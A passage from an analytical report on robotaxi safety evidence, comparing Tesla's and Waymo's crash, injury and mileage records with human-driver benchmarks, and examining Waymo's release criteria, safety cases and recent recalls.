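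Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Miami in July without safety monitors, though only in what The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor* calls a small patch of West Miami, well away from downtown. Orlando and Tampa followed that month. By early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), Tesla had removed monitors from most of its operations, but not in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules still required one.

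### The crash record under monitors

Tesla had run its Austin service with monitors for seven months when it removed the first of them. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 reported crashes up to mid-February. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* cites an earlier Electrek count of nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, which is nearly the same rate.

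How bad this is depends on the human figure beside it. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) offers three:

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Robotaxi's crash rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes recorded by police | 500,000 | about 9 |
| Estimate that includes unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, the 95 per cent range for the true rate is one crash every 34,000 to 105,000 miles, and even the better end is about twice as bad as the most lenient benchmark. Differences in definitions could explain a good part of the gap.

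Police seldom hear about crashes like these. The nine that Electrek listed include one car hitting an animal, one backing into something at 6 mph and one striking a fixed object in a car park. Tesla had to report all of them, but a human driver who scrapes a post in a car park usually tells nobody, so the first benchmark makes human drivers look much safer than they are. The benchmark also understates how often each driver is in a crash. Its rate of one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles is close to RAND's national rate of 190 per 100 million miles, which counts a collision between two cars once, whereas a fleet operator counts every collision that any of its cars is in. If all crashes involved two cars, the average human driver would be in one every 250,000 miles, and the multiple of nine would fall to about four and a half before any allowance for unreported crashes.

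Tesla avoids this second fault in its benchmark for FSD by counting vehicles instead of crashes. It starts from federal estimates of collisions in which at least one car needed a tow. It then estimates minor collisions by multiplying these by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. The 229,000-mile figure therefore depends on what Tesla's sensors register as a minor collision, which may exclude a touch at walking pace that NHTSA's order covers.

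The mileage is no more certain than the crash count. Electrek extrapolated the 800,000 miles from a chart in one of Tesla's quarterly reports, and Fortune (2026) describes the total as paid miles. Robotaxis also drive without passengers to reach the next customer or a charger, and crashes on those trips still count. If those trips added 50% to the mileage, the rate would be one crash every 86,000 miles. But if the chart includes paid rides outside Austin, the Austin cars drove less than 800,000 miles and their crash rate was higher. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, believes nobody can calculate meaningful rates for companies that withhold their mileage, and its researchers had to discard roughly a quarter of reported crashes, many of them duplicates.

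All of these miles were supervised, so the crash count alone does not show how many crashes the monitors prevented, as with the hypothetical systems A and B. Accounts of each crash would help by showing whether the monitor had acted, but Tesla withheld them as confidential business information, while its competitors published theirs. The reports can also change, and Fortune (2026) found that Tesla later amended its report of a July 2025 crash to show that somebody had gone to hospital.

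The fourfold and ninefold figures are therefore too uncertain to quote as measurements. Still, the public record of the monitored service contained no reason to remove the monitors.

### Driverless miles in 2026

Tesla began to publish driverless totals in July, and by December it had announced a figure that nobody outside the company could interpret.

| Date in 2026 | Miles | What the total covers |
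|---|---|---|
| End of June | 2.4 million | Paid rides, with and without monitors |
| 22 July | 380,000 | Driverless |
| 3 September | 1 million | Driverless |
| 18 October | 3.11 million | Driverless |
| 2 December | 10 million | "Autonomous" |

*Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) gives the first total. Together, the two totals suggest that people were still supervising at least five-sixths of the service's driving half a year after the first driverless rides.

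*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla made the "zero notable incidents" claim on its earnings call. Teslarati words the claim as no notable incidents caused by the vehicles themselves, so Tesla judged both which incidents were notable and who was to blame. Even if the claim is accepted, the distance was too short to prove much. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* took a human benchmark of 2.78 incidents per million miles and calculated that an average driver would have a 35 per cent chance of covering the same distance without an incident. The arithmetic is correct (e<sup>−0.38 × 2.78</sup> is 0.35).

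Tesla's first Robotaxi Safety Report, published on 21 October, was a real improvement, because it gave miles by city and by some driving conditions. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reproduces the figures for 22 January to 18 October:

| | Driverless miles | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2,118,015 | 68 per cent |
| Dallas | 608,130 | 20 per cent |
| Houston | 225,964 | 7 per cent |
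| Orlando, Tampa and Miami together | 160,432 | 5 per cent |
| At night | 862,000 | 28 per cent |
| In rush hour | 575,000 | 18 per cent |
| In rain | 113,000 | 4 per cent |

TecnoAndroid gives no breakdown by road type or speed, but other sources report the service's hours. In early September it ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., down from a 2 a.m. close for much of the previous year. By October, rides in Austin ran until midnight. "Night" in the table therefore mostly means evening, and the fleet drove little or not at all in the hours after midnight, when more of the other drivers are drunk or tired.

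AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its staff wrote with AI and then edited, counts 43 robotaxi crash reports in NHTSA's files since the service began, up from 22 in July. In half of them the robotaxi was moving at 1 mph or less just before the crash, and none happened on a highway. AutoGuide attributes this to Tesla's restriction of paid rides to low-speed surface streets and car parks. That probably explains part of it, but a median of 1 mph also suggests that many of the cars were standing still when somebody hit them. This was the case in two of the four driverless-service crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seater without steering wheel or pedals. In the other two, the car drove into a water-filled pothole and over a kerb. The pothole crash happened with a monitor on board, a month after Tesla had opened service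 in three cities without monitors.

The Safety Report excludes miles driven with a monitor and those driven by the Cybercab prototypes that Tesla tests with a steering wheel and a driver. NHTSA records the prototypes' crashes in a separate file, along with those of driver-assistance systems such as FSD. In September, one prototype was in a 5 mph collision in Austin that put someone in hospital with a minor injury, and another collided with a car at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla redacted its account of both. A driverless total should exclude the prototypes because a person sat at the wheel, but the count of "zero injuries" therefore covers only part of what Tesla's automated cars did that autumn.

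Remote operators also remain. Motorhead (2026), an analyst hostile to Tesla, found in the blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that remote operators were involved in five of the crash reports. Motorhead also argues that robotaxi crashes have lately increased faster than miles, but this depends on which miles are counted. Between July and October, crash reports about doubled while driverless miles rose eightfold. However, the reports also cover monitored cars, and Tesla did not publish their mileage for the same dates.

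On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised rides or test driving from before the service opened. If every mile was driverless, the fleet drove 6.9 million miles in the 45 days after 18 October, compared with 2.1 million in the 45 days before. This is possible, because the pace had already more than tripled once, between the summer and the early autumn, and the fleet had grown to over 1,300 cars. It is equally possible that Tesla included a few million monitored miles and the driverless total was much lower. Until Tesla defines "autonomous", the 10 million figure cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, and the October total remains the best one available.

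### No injuries in 3.11 million miles

Tesla reported no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over those miles. By the failure-free calculation that RAND used, the 95 per cent upper limit on the injury rate is 2.996 divided by 3.11 million miles, or 0.96 per million miles.

RAND's rate for human drivers is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Since 0.96 is higher, the record does not show that Tesla's cars injure people less often than the average American driver does. But other human benchmarks give the opposite verdict:

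| Human benchmark | Injuries or injury crashes per million miles | Expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, reported injuries | 0.77 | 2.4 | 9 per cent |
| RAND, with unreported injuries added | 1.03 | 3.2 | 4 per cent |
| Tesla's estimate | 2.9 | 9.1 | 0.01 per cent |
| Waymo's urban benchmark | 3.9 | 12.1 | under 0.001 per cent |

Tesla bases its estimate on local police reports and crash-investigation data, according to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The last row is based on Waymo's safety figures. Waymo claims 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 170.7 million miles in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. It puts the reduction at 82 per cent, which implies that human drivers would have had about 663 injury crashes, or 3.9 per million miles.

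The highest benchmark is five times the lowest, though both describe American drivers. RAND's covers the whole country, including long stretches of rural road and interstate with few junctions. City streets have more crashes per mile because they have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars. RAND also divides the nation's injuries by the nation's miles. If two cars collide and one person is hurt, RAND counts one injury, but each car's operator would have to record it. If every injury came from a two-car crash, the comparable rate for a fleet would be 1.54 per million miles. Counting injured people instead of crashes, however, raises RAND's rate, because one crash can injure several people. NHTSA also estimates, in a figure Tesla cites, that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

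An urban benchmark is fairer for a taxi service on city streets, and Tesla's record is good against it. Even with three injury crashes over the same distance instead of none, the upper limit would be 2.5 per million miles, still below Tesla's estimate for human drivers. A single injury crash would, however, push the upper limit above RAND's adjusted figure of 1.03. To bring the limit below the unadjusted figure of 0.77, Tesla needed another 780,000 miles without an injury, a distance its cars were covering in about 17 days.

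Neither urban benchmark fits exactly. An ideal one would cover people driving on the same streets, at the same speeds and during the same hours. Excluding driving after midnight would lower the human rate, and so would excluding faster roads, since a collision at 20 mph injures fewer people than one at 50. Without mileage data by road and speed, nobody outside Tesla can make these adjustments. To reverse the conclusion, they would have to lower the human rate by about two-thirds from Tesla's estimate, to 0.96.

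The other zeros are weaker evidence. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have set off airbags 4.1 times over the same distance, so an average driver would have about a 2 per cent chance of setting off none. Human drivers would have hit an average of slightly more than 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists, which gives them almost a 60 per cent chance of hitting nobody. The 3.11 million miles therefore provide almost no evidence about the danger to pedestrians. For deaths, they are about one per cent of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

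An overall upper limit on the injury rate also hides the higher limits for conditions with few miles. The 113,000 miles in rain are compatible with a rate as high as 26 injuries per million miles, and the 160,000 miles in Florida with a rate as high as 19. More than two-thirds of the total miles were driven in the last six and a half weeks, when Tesla introduced the Cybercab to the public service and was changing the software. An injury count also omits bad driving that hurts nobody. When the Safety Report came out, NHTSA was examining complaints that robotaxis had exceeded the speed limit near schools, none of which involved a collision.

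### What the ten billion miles measured

In May, Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles driven with FSD switched on. This total is useful to a company that trains its software on recordings from customers' cars, because it limits how many rare events the recordings can contain. It does not measure how many they do contain, or whether the software handles those events better after training. A fleet could reach 10 billion miles with a thousand recordings of one rare event and none of another.

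The mix of roads can change as total mileage rises. Motorhead notes from Tesla's reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year. At those shares, between 3.6 and 4.2 billion of the 10 billion miles resembled the driving a robotaxi does. A target stated in city miles or in encounters with named hazards would have served the purpose better, but it would have been harder to announce.

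More importantly, Musk's criterion did not include how often customers had to take over, even though one was ready to do so during all 10 billion miles.

Tesla did not treat 10 billion miles as sufficient after FSD passed that total in May. The company extended its driverless service into the evening early that month, and Teslarati named highways and more varied weather as possible later steps. On the July earnings call, Musk said Tesla was adding cars and cities "as fast as humanly possible" while focusing on safety (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In September, when a rider asked for Cybercab trips all night, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, replied that this would take another month or so and depended on the next piece of v15, a new software version.

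## Waymo's release decision and its crash record without drivers

Musk's target does not explain how Tesla decided that Austin was ready. Waymo has published much more about how it makes this decision, though not the numbers it uses. By September 2020, around the time it opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public, its software had driven over 20 million miles on public roads in more than 25 cities. Only 74,000 of those 20 million miles were driverless (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). In early 2020 the Phoenix service provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, 5 to 10 per cent of them without an operator. Waymo therefore had to decide almost entirely from supervised miles, simulation and engineering argument.

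### Supervised driving, simulation and the test track

When Waymo enters a new area, its staff first drive the cars manually. The software then drives with a trained operator on board, and Waymo removes the operator once it judges the car ready for that area.

After an operator takes over, engineers simulate whether the car would have braked in time and how other people on the road would have reacted. The result depends on a model of human reactions, about which Webb and colleagues admit "a fair degree of uncertainty".

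Engineers also test new software on recordings of earlier drives. These tests are much faster than driving, and individual developers can run them themselves, but the results are less credible because the software never controls a real car. Webb and colleagues consider neither simulation nor real driving enough on its own.

Ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so Waymo tests its software's collision avoidance in thousands of simulated ones. In each, the software must brake or swerve at once, mostly because another road user has done something dangerous. Waymo takes these situations from crash databases, studies of human driving and its own recordings. It compares the software's performance with a model of a human driver who is sober and looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average driver.

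Waymo can use the test track to try some of these situations with a real car and to check the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated car stops in 30 metres under hard braking but the real one needs 35, the simulated car will avoid some crashes that the real one would not.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million supervised miles, including simulated outcomes of takeovers. It grades collisions by severity, from S0 (lowest) to S3 (highest). Those miles were enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rates of S0 and S1 collisions. S2 and S3 collisions are much rarer, so Waymo had to rely more on its scenario tests for them.

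### How a safety case works

The standard UL 4600, written by the certification company Underwriters Laboratories and the consultancy Edge Case Research, proposes using a safety case to combine such different kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its car can stop safely if the main computer fails. It argues that a second computer, with its own power supply, will take over and brake. Its evidence might be track tests in which engineers switch off the main computer at different speeds. A reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, both power supplies might run through the same connector, or the car might stop on a railway crossing. The developer must answer each doubt with more evidence, change the design or weaken the claim.

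UL 4600 requires the developer to state its safety goals and show with evidence how the system meets them. It does not prescribe a design process or a test method, so a developer can choose evidence that suits its technology. The disadvantage is that two companies can follow the standard with arguments too different to compare.

Waymo's overall claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes the definition from the international standard ISO 26262, under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition includes no numerical limit, so the company has to supply one. Waymo divides the claim by type of hazard: hardware failures, bad driving by the software, and mistakes in the service around the vehicle, for example in maintenance. *Assessing a Safety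 Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking from the bottom up how well the evidence supports each claim.

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, has published the outline of its safety case. The overall claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives proficiently, handles its own faults, improves continuously, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a company that can be trusted. *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, a paper by Aurora, explains that a safety case should cover company-wide processes, such as safety management, as well as vehicle engineering.

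In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in that seat at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks, although Aurora maintained that its safety case did not require one. A company's own safety case may not satisfy a supplier that has separate liability.

### Twelve criteria and a mileage cap

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company does this kind of review before expanding to a new area, introducing a new vehicle or installing software that affects safety.

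| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, with their likelihood and worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous actions by others, compared with a model driver |
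| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in actual or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury |
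| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | Problems that emerge in service, with the option of suspending it |

None of Waymo's twelve release criteria requires a set number of miles. Waymo uses miles mainly to predict collision risk. The prediction combines real crashes with simulated outcomes of near misses, taken from testing and from earlier versions that still behave like the new one. Waymo also checks whether the new version is worse than the last.

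The high-severity assessment is a coverage criterion that is also meant to account for situations missing from the list. Waymo tracks how often it finds new situations that could cause serious injury. Frequent discoveries mean the list is far from complete. A drop in discoveries is encouraging, but it could also mean the cars keep driving in the same places.

Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's final step as a qualitative judgement rather than a score added up from the results. No criterion outranks the others, although a single event has in the past blocked one deployment and restricted another. Waymo's approval also sets which roads and weather the release covers, how quickly the software spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided among cities. A city with heavier or less predictable rain may be allotted fewer miles.

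Waymo thus stages its releases by capping the miles each one may drive after approval, whereas a data-count criterion would require a minimum number of miles before approval. But Favarò and colleagues publish neither the caps nor the targets for the twelve criteria, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how cautious the stages are.

### The company as judge of its own argument

Waymo's staff choose the measures, propose the targets, run the tests and write the reports. A steering committee of senior managers reviews them, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the targets and the release that has to meet them. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, so it included people with an interest in launching. In 2021 Waymo proposed that regulation begin with companies certifying their own safety cases.

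Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may leave out the rest. To counter this, Waymo separates roles. The safety experts who wrote the case did not develop or run the methods it describes, the owners of those methods checked it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checked it for bias. Waymo also sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

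These measures guard reasonably well against honest self-deception but less well against commercial pressure, because everyone involved works for Waymo. Outsiders can criticise the published method, but they would need to see the evidence and the targets to judge whether a particular release was safe.

The experience of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gives some support to the objection. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crash rates in San Francisco using about a million driverless miles by Waymo and 750,000 by Cruise. Waymo's rate was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was well above it. Both companies had decided that their cars could drive without an operator, so the public could learn little about safety from that decision alone.

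Outsiders can partly check Waymo's release decision against evidence that the company does not fully control. Once the cars are driverless, Waymo must report their crashes to NHTSA, and it voluntarily publishes their mileage. Outsiders can use this data to judge whether the cars' safety record is good. They can't tell whether Waymo predicted that record correctly, because they don't have the crash rates it forecast before release. The data also comes too late to protect people on the road during the first months.

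### Where the 95 and 82 per cent come from

Waymo's Safety Impact page claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, the company's best-known figure, and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) repeated the first figure in September 2026. The page's data to the end of June 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. The total had passed 200 million in February, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of how to insure such fleets.

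The 95 per cent reduction is in crashes in which police recorded a serious injury or a death, regardless of who was hurt or at fault. Waymo had 55 fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Dividing 55 by the unrounded reduction of 94.82 per cent gives about 58 expected crashes, compared with 3 that happened. The 82 per cent reduction is in crashes with any reported injury. Waymo had 841 fewer of these, or about 183 compared with an expected 1,024.

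Waymo shows its 95 per cent confidence intervals as bars on charts. An exact Poisson calculation, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95 per cent interval of 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in serious crashes, if the human rate is treated as known. For all injury crashes, the interval is 79 to 85 per cent. Chance is unlikely to explain either reduction, but the figure for serious crashes is based on only three crashes.

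Earlier editions show how the figures moved, with the March data coming from Waymo's *From the road* (2026):

| Data to | Driverless miles | Reduction in serious crashes | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92 per cent | 82 per cent |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94 per cent | 82 per cent |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95 per cent | 82 per cent |

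The percentage rose from 92 to 95 because the cars drove another 100 million miles without another serious crash. Both sets of figures work out at three serious crashes, compared with 38 expected by December. Human drivers would have had about 20 over the additional distance. At its earlier rate, Waymo would have had fewer than two, so having none would not be surprising, and the rise does not show that the driving improved.

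Some recent crashes may also be missing from the count of serious ones, because Waymo obtains the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

### The choice of human benchmark

The size of the reduction depends as much on the human drivers in the comparison as on Waymo's cars. The June figures for injury crashes vary widely between cities:

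| | Miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71 per cent |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90 per cent |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65 per cent |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84 per cent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87 per cent |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent |

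Waymo's injury crash rate is only slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The Bay Area accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but over half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Without the Bay Area, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent.

The human rate there is high partly because Waymo adjusts it. The company starts with police-recorded crashes and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The adjustment is sensible because a city-wide average would include quiet suburbs that robotaxis seldom visit, but it makes the 82 per cent depend on a model as well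 as on counts.

Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for unreported injury crashes, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total. Without this correction, human drivers would have had about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74 per cent. The estimate is national, and the true share may differ from city to city. However, Waymo's count includes crashes in which someone only alleged an injury. The company makes no correction for serious injuries, which people are more likely to report.

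The location adjustment works by district, so it does not distinguish a main road from the quiet street next to it. It also does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more per mile late at night, so the benchmark understates the comparable human crash rate if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars, and overstates it if they do less.

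Waymo's benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Before a release, Waymo compares its software with a sober driver who is watching the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Under the deliberately harsh assumption that sober, attentive drivers have only half the average rate of injury crashes and that police hear of every injury crash, the benchmark would fall to 348 crashes, still nearly twice Waymo's 183.

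Insurance data allow Waymo to be compared with people driving newer cars, though not specifically with better drivers. The insurance study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covers 25.3 million miles. Waymo's property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than those for human drivers in general, and its bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with people driving recent models, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

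Some of the benefit may come from empty seats, since a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passenger. But empty seats probably don't explain most of it, because crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle, because police data on human drivers do the same. This applies the same rule to Waymo and human drivers, but it would exclude a crash in which a cyclist swerves around a badly stopped robotaxi and hits another car. The omission could be important because the robotaxi's usual response to trouble is to stop.

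The reduction in Waymo's injury crashes varied by type. Waymo had 15 with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. Its 88 rear-end crashes, almost half of its total, were only 48 per cent below the expected 169. Waymo's table does not show which vehicle hit which. In the 6.1 million supervised miles that Schwall and colleagues analysed, however, Waymo's car ran into the one in front only once, in simulation, after another driver had cut in and braked. Most of the 88 were therefore probably caused by someone driving into the back of a Waymo, which software can do less to prevent.

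*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in automated and human driving without using mileage. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share of all crashes falls too. The study finds that its results agree in direction with earlier comparisons by Waymo's researchers. But the mix can't show whether the total number of crashes is high or low.

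### An outside check by the insurers' institute

Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal, where the latest paper covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures apply that method to data that no journal has reviewed. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because the crash reports are public and Waymo provides the mileage and benchmarks for download. Repeating it is more likely to reveal arithmetic errors than a choice of benchmark that favours Waymo.

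The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 4.06. For these rates, IIHS researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and kept the 22 per cent that they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

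IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Yet Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes among these three cities in San Francisco. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on few miles. The two sources count different crashes over different years, so their results do not contradict each other. Waymo may have many minor collisions in San Francisco and few that hurt anyone. Still, the IIHS result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 90 per cent figure for that city.

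Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars evidently do much of their driving on slow streets, where a collision is less likely to injure someone. Choosing quiet streets does protect people, but this protection comes partly from the route and would not carry over to a service on fast roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

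IIHS's funding is independent of Waymo, but Waymo lists the institute as a research partner, and the institute relied on Waymo's mileage figures. The agreement on injury crashes is the best evidence that the 82 per cent figure is roughly right for the places and roads it covers.

### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's total includes every driverless mile since the service began, across many software versions and several types of vehicle. It therefore describes an average of past versions, weighted most heavily toward recent ones because 37 per cent of the miles entered the count in the first half of 2026.

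The December edition adds about 61 injury crashes and 100.6 million miles to the June totals. That is roughly 0.61 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. The difference could easily be chance, and the new total includes Atlanta for the first time. But there is no sign that the cars got worse as the service grew.

A bad version could run for a few weeks without noticeably changing these numbers. Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes per version for a firm conclusion, and it relies on its twelve criteria to judge each new version before release. The safety of each new version therefore depends on that review, which the crash record gives some reason to trust.

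### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo counts deaths among serious crashes rather than reporting them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. If it left deaths out, a system would appear safer when its crashes killed people instead of seriously injuring them.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not claim to have had none. With one death, the 95 per cent upper limit on the death rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, and with three it would be 2.9. Both are above the national rate of 1.09 that RAND used, so the record can't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

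Waymo may soon be able to show that its death rate is below the national one. If the true rate were 80 per cent lower, Waymo would need about 580 million miles for a better than four-in-five chance of proving the difference. The fleet would reach that total in about a year and a half at its early 2026 pace. However, the right benchmark for city streets without freeways may differ from the national rate, and an update to the cars could change their death rate in the meantime.

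The evidence that Waymo's software would prevent deaths is indirect so far. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. One would expect the first result, since the software doesn't speed and can't be drunk. The second is more impressive, but Waymo ran both tests on its own software in its own simulator. The reconstructions also cover only crashes that humans caused, so they leave out unfamiliar errors that software might make.

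### What this record could not have told Waymo in 2020

None of this evidence existed by September 2020. At the human injury-crash rate for Phoenix in Waymo's current figures, an average driver would be expected to have 0.14 injury crashes over 74,000 miles and would have an 87 per cent chance of having none. Driving that distance without an injury crash would therefore have shown almost nothing about Waymo's safety. To show that its injury-crash rate was no higher than the human one, Waymo would have needed about 1.5 million driverless miles without an injury crash. To show the same for serious crashes, it would have needed 30 million miles without one.

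In February, Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles, with two collisions of the kind that people report to the police. In 2024, a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than among human drivers. The Swiss Re study later that year still covered less than the 30 million miles needed to assess serious crashes.

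Waymo could not have waited for this evidence, because only cars without operators can produce it, but it could keep the first stage small. If its cars had been ten times as dangerous as Phoenix's human drivers, they would have caused between one and two injury crashes in those 74,000 miles. A company watching every trip might have noticed the problem by then, from near misses if not crashes, and put the operators back.

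Waymo faces the same gap in evidence whenever it extends the service to a new kind of road. It excludes freeways from its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so it must again rely on prediction and start small there. The 271 million miles on city streets are of limited help because few involved merging at 65 mph or stopping safely among vehicles travelling at that speed.

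## Waymo's failures with school buses, floods and construction zones

Waymo began driverless freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. A year later, California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. In the meantime, Waymo recalled its cars for passing stopped school buses and for driving into flood water, while its injury rate on city streets stayed low.

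In a recall, a manufacturer formally tells NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect and how it will fix the defect. Waymo owns its cars and can usually fix them with a software update, so they stay in service. In all three cases, cars failed again after Waymo's first attempt at a fix.

| Failure | Vehicles recalled | Waymo's response | Next known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update, completed 17 November 2025 | January 2026 at the latest |
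| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026 | May 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | None yet | Operational changes after 20 April 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
| The same | 3,871 | Software update, completed 29 June 2026 | October 2026 |
| The same | 4,488 | Further update, 6 November 2026 | Within days |

### School buses

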